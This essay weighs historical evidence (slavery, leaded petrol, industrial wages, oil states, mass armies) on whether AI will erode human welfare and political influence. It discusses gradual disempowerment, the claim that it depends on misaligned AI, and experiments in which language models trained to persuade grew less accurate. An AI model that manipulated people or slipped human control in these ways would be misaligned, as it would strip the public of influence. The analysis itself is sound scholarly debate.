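Technology deserves much of the credit for longer lives, though not all. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancy in the 1930s and the 1960s. He found that life expectancy at a given income was higher in the 1960s, and he attributed 75% to 90% of the worldwide gain to factors other than a country's own income. Vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides are likely factors, but so are the public health services that delivered them.

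Welfare still depends heavily on getting existing technology to the people who need it. About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, most from causes that proven, low-cost measures can prevent, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Deaths before age five have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed by over 60% since 2015.

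Andreessen's figure for how little innovators keep comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which covers American firms outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially captured about 7% of the value their innovations created as extra profit and lost roughly a fifth of that each year as rivals caught up, so they kept about 2.2% over the life of an innovation. This is an average for an economy in which most firms had rivals, and a firm whose technology nobody could copy would keep more. The calculation leaves out harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product.

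Technology has an excellent record on child survival, but only for roughly the last two centuries. Volk and Atkinson found that about 49% of children died in hunter-gatherer societies, almost exactly the share in the farming societies and empires that came later. By this measure, ten thousand years of ploughs, iron, writing and ocean-going ships made no visible difference. A careful forecaster in 1750 would have seen no reason to expect improvement and would have been badly wrong, so extrapolating from the past can also make people too pessimistic.

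### Farming, the cotton gin and leaded petrol

Farming may have made the people who took it up less healthy. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the skeletons and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. After allowing for genetic differences, they found that early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests that the farmers ate worse or fell ill more often as children. Their descendants regained most of the height by the Iron Age, several thousand years later. The sample is small, and the result is only just statistically significant. Skeletons can also be misleading because illness marks the bones only if a person survives it for some time, so a damaged skeleton may belong to one of the tougher members of a group.

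If the finding is right, the switch to farming harmed the farmers and their children, and it is not clear what ended the harm. They could not easily go back to foraging, because farming feeds more people per acre. Once the population had grown, many would have starved.

The harm from the cotton gin is much better documented. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a machine that separated cotton fibre from seed, which made short-staple cotton profitable to grow across the American South. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Owners and traders forced about a million people to move from the older slave states to the cotton frontier. The gin was not the only cause, since British spinning mills supplied the demand and the enslaved population would have grown somewhat anyway. But the gin helped make slavery more profitable at a time when some Americans expected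 it to fade.

A civil war and a constitutional amendment ended slavery in the United States in 1865, seventy-two years after Whitney invented the cotton gin. Meanwhile, people in much of the world benefited from cheaper clothes. No later invention corrected the harm, since machines that could pick cotton came into wide use only in the mid-twentieth century.

This case is also awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who think that people did well because employers and rulers needed them. The planters used force to keep enslaved workers because they needed them badly. Being needed can give people bargaining power, but only if they can withhold what others need.

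Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning the following year, and public health researchers warned about the additive at the time. American regulators began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, to childhood lead exposure, most of it from petrol.

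Leaded gasoline harmed everyone who lived near traffic, and children most of all. Scientists who measured lead in the environment helped to end its use, as did regulators. Another technology, the catalytic converter, also helped, because carmakers were fitting it to meet new limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins it. This is the kind of correction that optimists expect, but it took half a century to begin, even in a rich democracy with a free press.

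None of these cases comes close to cancelling the fall in child mortality, so the first step of the argument holds as a claim about total welfare. But that total is little comfort to a person enslaved in Mississippi in 1850, and we cannot tell from it how long the next harm would last.

### Why British wages lagged behind output

The Industrial Revolution is the most relevant case for AI, because economists can compare output with wages. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the English working class in 1845, as the pause was ending.

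The wage equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, the wage stays at 60. Something similar happened on Allen's figures, with labour's share falling from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, while capital owners' share rose from 20% to over 40%.

Allen explains both the pause and its end with one model. Britain's economy at the time used capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions. He estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, meaning that when the price of labour rose by 10% relative to that of capital, firms used only about 2% more capital per worker. New techniques made each worker more productive, which left the economy short of machines, buildings and urban housing to go with that labour. This shortage raised the rate of profit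 from about 10% to over 20%. Owners of capital saved about a fifth of their profits, whereas workers on average saved nothing. As the owners invested those savings, capital became less scarce and wages began to rise along with output.

The new capital needed workers. If AI let machines do the workers' jobs too, further investment would add to the supply of labour instead of making labour scarcer, and the process that ended Allen's pause might not occur. This extends his model to a case he did not study, but it is a reason not to treat the British recovery as a law of technological change.

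In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) disputes whether owners gained at workers' expense. He first corrects the 46% figure to 39%. He then argues that wages should be adjusted for the prices of the food, rent and clothing workers bought when judging how well they lived, but for the prices of what the economy produced when calculating labour's share of income. The two measures diverged because manufactured goods such as cotton cloth were becoming cheaper. Using the second measure and newer estimates of national income, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while landlords' share fell.

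On this account, workers' pay rose little because output per worker rose little. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and the purchasing power of earnings by 11.6%, or about 0.2% a year. Crafts considers this quite a good result because Britain's population was growing much faster than its earlier economy could have supported. He estimates that in that earlier economy, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

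Specialists disagree even about the basic wage figures. Crafts cites two higher estimates of the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840, 35% and 46.5%, but sees no good reason to prefer either to the lower ones.

Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". If Crafts is right, critics of the disempowerment arguments no longer have to explain away a famous case of machines enriching owners at workers' expense, but they also can't cite it as evidence that workers recover from such a shock.

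### Whether growth or bargaining power spread the gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically raise wages. They call the belief that it does the "productivity bandwagon". Employers compete for workers when an additional worker would add a lot to output, but technology can raise average output per worker without raising the amount an additional worker would add.

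Suppose a workshop employs 100 people who make 1,000 chairs a month. The owner installs machines that make 2,000 chairs a month and need only ten people to watch them. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 200, but an eleventh worker would add no output, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise anybody's pay.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in the gains from technology under two conditions. Inventors and firms must develop technology that gives people new and useful things to do, instead of only replacing them. Workers also need enough power, through unions, votes and public opinion, to claim part of the profits. In their history of Britain, both conditions were mostly absent in the early factories and became more common in the second half of the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries created many kinds of jobs and workers gained political rights.

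Economists who give more credit to growth itself can reply that cheaper chairs leave buyers with money to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. They can also point to Allen's model, which reproduces the stagnation of wages and the approximate date they began to rise without including unions, elections or factory laws. The timing also fits poorly with Acemoglu and Johnson's account, because wages started to keep pace with output around 1840, well before Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

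Bargaining power therefore seems a poor explanation for the end of the pause. It may better explain why wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century, or why working hours fell and factories became safer, which Allen's model does not address. It is clearly the better explanation for the end of slavery, since economic growth had been strengthening slavery.

Worries about AI could be justified even if Acemoglu and Johnson are wrong about some things. The benefits of past technology may have depended on unions and votes, as they argue, or on growth that created demand for people's work. In either case, anyone forecasting the effects of AI has to judge whether that condition will still hold.

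### Bostrom's two objections to extrapolation

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom criticised the belief that past progress will continue. He called this belief Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best. On this view, further development will be good because evolution produced minds and language, and culture and technology then produced much else of value.

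Bostrom had two main reasons to doubt that technological progress is beneficial by default. First, only creatures with a fortunate history are around to look back on it, so they would see a run of successes even if most histories ended badly. Second, competition favours whatever spreads, which may stop being what we value. In one of his scenarios, minds that spend time on play or feeling lose out to minds that only work, until a complex and productive economy contains nobody whose welfare matters.

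The best objection is that technology, unlike genes, spreads because people choose it. Parents wanted their children to live, so they sought out vaccines, and firms and governments had reasons to supply them. Choices like these explain the historical record, so someone who extrapolates from it has a reason to do so. But that reason holds only if people keep choosing which technologies spread, and disempowerment would weaken their ability to choose.

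In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom agrees that the effect of the balls drawn so far has been "overwhelmingly positive", but he says we have avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy.

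Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out, by luck, that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have removed all metal and glass from the world. They could have closed physics departments, but students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have copied the method.

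Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

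Gradual disempowerment could happen while output rose and nobody died, so it would not count as devastation by this standard. It resembles another danger Bostrom mentions, an economically attractive process whose terrible side effects are hard to regulate.

He also notes that inventions have destroyed societies other than their inventors'. The ships that carried Europeans across the oceans and the weapons they brought could count as a black ball for the Indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Statistics on the welfare of living people leave out those who died and the descendants they would have had, which makes such an invention look better than it was.

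The urn model is misleading in one respect, because real inventions change how dangerous later ones are. A century of medical advances, for example, has made a man-made pandemic easier to survive. A society that stopped inventing would go without future defences as well as future weapons. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he says that a protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. The objection shows that the order of inventions matters and that more invention need not mean more danger, but it does not show that defences will arrive before the weapons they counter.

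### Ninety-nine good draws

A clean record is evidence that catastrophes are rare, but not that they are rare enough to make the next invention a good bet. Suppose that 99 inventions have each brought a benefit of 10, for a total of 990. Suppose also that every invention carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that costs 2,000. The chance of drawing 99 times without a catastrophe is

$$0.99^{99} \approx 0.37,$$

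so nobody should find the clean record surprising. The expected value of the hundredth invention is nevertheless negative:

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 2000 = -10.1.$$

If the risk were 0.1% instead, the expected value would be about +8, and the chance of a clean record would be about 91%. A clean record is only about two and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so it is weak evidence about which risk we face, even though the difference determines whether the next draw is worth taking. The record does count against large risks, since a 3% risk per invention would give only about a 5% chance of 99 clean draws.

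RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tried to estimate the risk from the record alone. He used Laplace's law of succession, which assumes no other information about how common something is. After $n$ draws without a black ball, it gives the chance of at least one in the next $m$ draws as $m/(n+m+1)$. Harling counted one draw per year for the 10,000 years since the start of farming and got a 1% chance of extinction in the next century. When he counted only the last 250 years, he got 28%. When he instead measured draws by economic output since 1750, he got 90%, because he expected far more output in the coming century.

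Harling warned against taking the model too literally, and the range of his answers is more informative than any one of them. The same clean record gives 1% or 90% depending on what counts as a draw, and nobody can tell from the record which definition is right. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, notes that the most severe global catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past events.

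In a comment on Harling's post, Nuño Sempere raised the problem of selection. Imagine a world with a 10% risk of extinction every year. After 250 years it would almost certainly be empty, but any survivors would look back on a history without extinction. Using Laplace's rule, they would estimate the next year's risk at about 0.4%. Harling replied that this problem may not apply to Bostrom's black balls, which need not kill everyone. It applies even less to disempowerment, because people who had lost their influence would still be alive to notice. The fact that humanity as a whole has never lost control to its machines is therefore evidence, although until recently no machine could have taken over much of what people decide.

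Sempere also found that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, partly because it leaves no room for the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. The example above shows how badly this can go. If each good draw is worth $B$ and a catastrophe costs $L$, the rule gives the next draw an expected value of

$$\frac{(n+1)B - L}{n+2}.$$

With $B = 10$ and $L = 2000$, the first draw is worth −995 and the hundredth about −9.9. Anyone who followed the rule would have refused the first invention and missed all 990 of the gains. If an argument from ignorance counts against AI, it would have counted even more strongly against vaccination.

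People can examine a technology before they depend on it, and what they learn can outweigh both the fact that no invention has yet destroyed civilization and the fear that an unknown one could. Szilard saw that a chain reaction could make a bomb almost twelve years before anyone exploded one, with no record of earlier nuclear disasters to guide him.

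## Whether technology has spread or concentrated political power

Technology has a much more mixed record on political power than on child survival, and one of the earliest large changes probably favoured rulers.

*The Origin of the State*, by the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022), found that growing cereals made pre-industrial societies more hierarchical. It combined records of those societies with estimates of how many calories the local land would yield from each kind of crop. The proposed reason is that cereals are easier to tax. Farmers harvest wheat or barley all at once and have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Cassava is much harder to seize because it can stay in the ground for months and rots soon after someone digs it up. The paper found no similar effect of more productive land, although the usual explanation for early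 states is that better harvests produced a surplus, which paid for kings and officials.

The kings in those early states depended on farmers for food but gave them very little influence. Over the past two centuries, though, political power has mostly spread. In 1800 no country let most of its adults vote, and now most countries hold elections of some kind. Anyone who expects power to stay this widely spread after AI needs an explanation for its spread that doesn't depend on people's work.

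### Duvenaud's account

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave an explanation that does depend on it in an 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because they needed them. In his account, freedom and private property produced the most growth, so states that refused them fell behind. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, and points out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He would not be very scared of a government of machines that still needed people in important roles, but he would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need them.

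His recent examples come from Canada. He believes that public health officials there wanted longer pandemic lockdowns and that the government ended them because it needed people back at work. His other example is the truckers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks to protest a vaccine rule. He says that nobody will have big trucks in the future. The trucker example is weak, because the government used emergency powers to clear the truckers away even though the country needed them.

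In a summary of the interview by Wilbin, Duvenaud calls himself an amateur and invites historians and social scientists to do better. Much of the scholarship behind his account is Charles Tilly's. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that rulers who wanted to win wars had to get soldiers, food and money from people who had other uses for them. Where rulers could not take these things by force, they bargained for them, granting parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions in return. Dutch merchants could move their wealth elsewhere, so their rulers had to negotiate. Russia's rulers also badly needed their people, but Russia had few such merchants, and the tsars imposed serfdom, giving landlords control over the peasants in exchange for service.

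Tilly also described armies that barely had to bargain with their own populations. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he noted that many newer states got weapons and expertise from foreign powers in return for commodities or an alliance. Some of their armies came to overshadow every other organisation in the country. An army of machines would have even less need to bargain with the population.

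A simple inequality captures the logic. A ruler who cares only about his own position will share power when

$$C < R + L,$$

where $C$ is what sharing power costs him, $R$ is the cost of holding people down by force, and $L$ is the work, taxes and military service he loses if he does so. Suppose that $C$ is 10, $R$ is 4 and $L$ is 20. Force would cost him 24, so he shares power. If machines then take over the work and the fighting, $L$ might fall to 1, and cheap surveillance might cut $R$ to 2. Force now costs 3, and he has no reason to share.

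The numbers are invented, but the inequality helps show why people could be comfortable without having influence. Food and housing get cheaper as an economy grows, so even a selfish ruler might keep people comfortable to avoid trouble. But the more a government controls, the more its rulers give up by letting other people decide.

### Whether rulers needed workers or soldiers

Some people who share Duvenaud's conclusion think he overstates how much people's labor has led rulers to treat them well. Rulers have always needed peasants to farm, yet for most of history they treated them badly. On this view, firearms changed this because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, so rulers had to care about the size and loyalty of the whole population. If that is right, people could lose their jobs to AI but keep their influence, as long as armies still needed them.

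Duvenaud uses the military argument too. He credits the political scientist Allan Dafoe with the idea that Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because musket armies were beating older kinds of army and needed educated recruits. The elites resisted, but competition forced them to go along.

The dates make this difficult. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, including 443 country-years of war. It compares wartime armies before and after three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways; and 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective.

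After 1859, armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Before the railways, an army mostly ate what it could find along its route, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Both measures fell after 1970, but this result is less certain because great powers fought few wars in those years.

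Onorato and colleagues found no clear jump in army size after 1789. Eloranta and Hoffman give the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars a larger role in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of the economic history of warfare, and write that these wars changed the nature of warfare. France's army did reach about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, roughly double its previous peak, but that was only 2.7% of the population. French forces in 1918 were more than six times as large as in 1812.

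Armies might also have grown because states became richer and wars more intense, rather than because of railways. To test this, Onorato and colleagues compared the British army with the British navy, which could not use trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy's manpower grew by a little over 150% and the army's by 1,231%.

They were explaining the size of armies and did not test whether large armies led to democracy. But their dates allow a rough check, and the military argument fits the history poorly. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but did not introduce conscription until 1916. It then gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, when soldiers' service was a powerful argument for doing so. Prussia had broad conscription from 1813, yet until 1918 it weighted votes by how much tax people paid. And since the 1970s, when great powers stopped needing mass armies,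 the number of democracies has more than doubled. That should not have happened if citizens' influence had depended mainly on the need for soldiers.

Defenders of Duvenaud's account can reply that one kind of power can be converted into another. For example, a government with enough money can hire foreign soldiers. Many modern armies, though small, could put down much larger protests than they do, but a crackdown would damage the economy, and many officers and voters would find it repugnant. This reply fits the decades since 1970 better than the argument from firearms, though it relies mostly on the economy and public attitudes.

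Rulers' need for capable people also explains the spread of schooling better than the spread of voting rights. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan 2021) covers 109 countries over 200 years. State-run primary schooling typically appeared almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to such schooling before the transition. So a ruler who needs educated people may educate them without giving them the vote.

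### Revolts, elite bargains and ideas

People can also frighten a government that has little need for their work. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter jobs. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) counted these riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Reform Act the following year.

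Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built a general theory on this kind of case in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). An elite that fears revolt can promise higher wages or lower bread prices, but nobody has a reason to believe it will keep the promise after the unrest ends. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it is harder to undo.

This gives critics of the disempowerment arguments some support, because the rioters had influence just as machines were making them less useful. But they gained little, since the 1832 Act mostly benefited the middle class and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. The threat of revolt also depends on $R$, the cost of repression, which AI could lower too.

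Elites sometimes share power for their own reasons. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that many wealthy people in Victorian Britain disliked a political system in which candidates won by doing favours for a few voters. The wealthy wanted sewers and clean water, and a larger electorate gave politicians a reason to provide them. Elites can have this motive even when the new voters are not useful workers, but only if the rich share some of the public's problems, as they did with cholera in Victorian Britain.

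Moral ideas matter too. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, although enslaved people had no votes in Parliament and their labour was still profitable. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. A large uprising in Jamaica had added to the pressure, but the decision is hard to explain without the campaigners who had persuaded the British public that slavery was wrong.

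Daniel Treisman (2020), another political scientist, doubts that rulers usually choose democracy. In *Democracy by Mistake* he reviewed every transition to democracy since 1800. Deliberate choices, such as concessions to avoid a revolution or to motivate soldiers, could explain at most a third of the transitions. In about two-thirds, the people in power were trying to prevent democracy and brought it about by mistake, for example by calling an election they lost.

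Duvenaud could accept this, because his argument is about which states prosper. Countries might become democracies by accident and stay democratic because it makes them rich and strong. Treisman's evidence is compatible with that version but doesn't particularly support it. His findings also suggest a danger unrelated to work. If autocrats lose power mainly through their own errors, good AI advice might help them keep it.

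### Oil states and retired voters

Rentier states offer a more direct test, since their governments need less from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He also found evidence that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and fund stronger security forces.

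However, comparing countries with one another can mislead. A state may depend on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing, and something in its earlier history may explain both the autocracy and the lack of industry. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) makes this criticism of earlier research and instead follows each country over time. An earlier draft (Haber and Menaldo 2008) had already reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy.

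Andersen and Ross replied that the long period this reappraisal covered, 1800 to 2006, hides a change. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the money from oil, and then governments took control of the industry. They find that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after that. The objection is reasonable because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. But it also means that the evidence for the theory comes from a few decades and a fairly small number of oil-rich autocracies, many of them in one region.

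Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the state hands out undemanding jobs that people can lose if they make trouble, with Norway, where a democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil wealth. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its example suggests that oil does not destroy strong institutions. But the Norwegian state still needs its workers, because its oil fund covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget and taxes cover most of the rest.

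The Gulf monarchies fit his account less well than he implies. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political influence. Citizens also have little say, but they live far better than the foreigners despite being much less necessary to the economy. Citizenship and family ties evidently protect people's living standards there even when the economy depends little on their work.

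In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the comparison with oil, arguing that governments and companies that get their income from AI will lose their reason to invest in people, much as oil states do. The comparison is useful for thinking about incentives, but the oil research is uncertain, so the comparison is too.

Retired people are the best evidence on the other side. They do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, against 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that Social Security helped cause such high turnout by giving older Americans the money and time to take part in politics and a benefit to defend. Many older Americans objected to paying for a 1988 expansion of Medicare, their public health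 insurance, and they got Congress to repeal it the next year.

Duvenaud expects people who live on a universal basic income to become something like full-time activists, since lobbying would be their only way to get more. He thinks a state in which 30% or 40% of people had so much free time would have to restrict protest or collapse. Retired people are some evidence against this, because they have free time and depend on the state, yet their political activity is mostly voting and writing to their representatives. But they also had careers, own homes and have working children, so a generation that never had jobs might behave differently.

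Institutions can preserve a group's influence long after its economic importance has faded. Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and largely missed out on the new wealth, as a warning to anyone who thinks legal ownership will keep humans in charge. But the House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911, more than a century after the first cotton mills. If ordinary citizens kept their votes for that long after AI had replaced them, they would have time to secure their position, although the Lords had the same chance and still lost their veto.

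### What surveillance and persuasion have done so far

Communication technology has helped whoever controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that the Nazis gained support more slowly in areas with radio while the Weimar government controlled the political news. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor, once his government controlled the broadcasts.

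The internet is harder to control from one place, and its political effects have varied by country. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies in *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy*. Digital media were associated with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. They were also associated with less trust in politics, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Most of the studies measured correlations, so they cannot show how much of this the internet caused.

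The evidence on AI surveillance is more worrying. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of unrest across China with government purchases of facial recognition, and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they looked at days with good weather, when people protest more. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. Winning the contracts also led the firms to develop more new software, including for commercial customers.

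China was a one-party state before it had facial recognition, so the study shows that AI can strengthen an autocracy, not that it can create one. Iran's use of similar tools has been far more violent. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet 2026) describes how the government, with help from Chinese companies, spent 15 years building a system of censorship and surveillance and then used it to crush protests in which at least 7,000 people died. Cameras can identify protesters, but Iran still relied on its security forces to do the killing, and they could in principle have refused, as Soviet troops did in Moscow in 1991, helping to defeat a coup.

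Arnet distinguishes three ways people can be safe from a powerful government or company. It may lack the power to hurt them, it may be restrained by courts, elections and competitors, or it may choose not to hurt them. AI surveillance increases its power to hurt them, so their safety depends more on those restraints and on its choices.

AI can also influence voters directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The models persuaded most when they filled their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

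The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas much of a canvasser's job is getting busy voters to listen. Rival parties can also use the same models, which may cancel out some of the effect. But a party that can persuade voters without volunteers no longer has to keep its volunteers happy, and volunteering has been one way for ordinary people to influence what parties do.

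### Whether AI differs in kind

Earlier machines took over some tasks but left rulers dependent on the people who did the rest. The railway replaced the supply wagon and let armies use far more soldiers. The threshing machine took over labourers' winter work, but farmers still needed them at harvest. Even the most mechanised armies have had crews who could disobey. AI would be an exception if it could do any task a person could, including new ones, so that no official or soldier was in a position to refuse.

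Present systems do not meet that demanding condition. Partial automation could still matter, because people's influence depends on how easily a ruler can replace them. If a government needed only a few thousand engineers and officers, those people would have most of the leverage over it.

The best argument that AI is not an exception is that AI models resemble earlier means of organising what people know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes this comparison, and finds the history of those earlier technologies, many of which changed societies profoundly for good and ill, more useful for judging AI than worries about superintelligent agents. On this view, a language model is more like a library or a bureaucracy than a new kind of citizen, and people will go on supplying the knowledge and deciding what to do with it. The comparison suits chatbots well, but it is less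 suited to AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, which are the systems that would replace officials and soldiers.

Critics can also accept that AI will replace people but deny that people will lose influence as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts what Kulveit and colleagues say about culture once human labour is obsolete, but argues that the routes to disempowerment still depend on AI being misaligned. If every AI system faithfully served some person, people would still make the decisions through those systems.

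The effect on political power then depends largely on who controls the AI. A police force of aligned AI would do what the interior minister wanted, and would be less likely than human police to refuse an order. Alignment would therefore keep humans in control without protecting the public's political influence.

Duvenaud calls aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. But he worries that people may see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as Europe's governments did before the First World War. He also worries that governments may keep the fully obedient systems for themselves and allow the public only restricted versions that won't help anyone organise an effective protest. Public chatbots are already restricted in China, where the leading ones refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

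## The claim that automation is inevitable and delay costs lives

While Duvenaud worries that people may fail to coordinate, the optimists Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI will fully automate human work whatever anyone does, and that people should speed this up. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and sells AI developers simulated work for training their models. Barnett is also the critic who found Dung's definition of disempowerment too vague.

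They hold a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues against this kind of determinism, saying that institutions and interests help decide which path technology takes.

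The argument has four steps:

1. People discover the order of inventions and do not choose it.
2. Humanity therefore has little control over its technological path.
3. Full automation is inevitable.
4. Full automation is also desirable, so we should speed it up.

### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

The best evidence for the first step is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain separately built jet engines in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. As a recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI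 trained it.

These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had died as a child, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and lived in industrial countries that wanted the metal, so we can infer little from the coincidence about a society with different science or different wants. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out anything that people could have invented but didn't.

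Barnett and colleagues therefore compare civilisations that had no contact with each other. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a rectangular grid, money, tax officials, hereditary nobles and a monarch. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem facing a society often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

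Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, calls this view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, he answers it with examples of technologies that people knew about and did not use. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but built no carts. In the second century BC, the Greeks made a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

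Some historians say there were no carts because there were no animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. The llamas are a weak example, since carts are little use on steep mountain paths with steps. The Greek computer is a better example, because a working technology disappeared for some 1,500 years.

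A determinist can answer that all these technologies spread in the end. Drago objects that a prediction without a deadline can never fail. Barnett and colleagues do make a testable claim, that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible, but the Greek computer counts against it. Saying that full automation will arrive eventually is much easier to defend but less useful, because a person who is 30 now has a large stake in whether it arrives in 2035 or 2085.

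The comparison with the Aztecs also leaves out the difference that mattered most in 1519, which was that the Spanish had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships. Within two years, they and their local allies had taken the Aztec capital. The two societies may have been on the same path, but the one further along conquered the other. Anyone worried about who will hold power therefore has reason to care about timing, even if the path is fixed.

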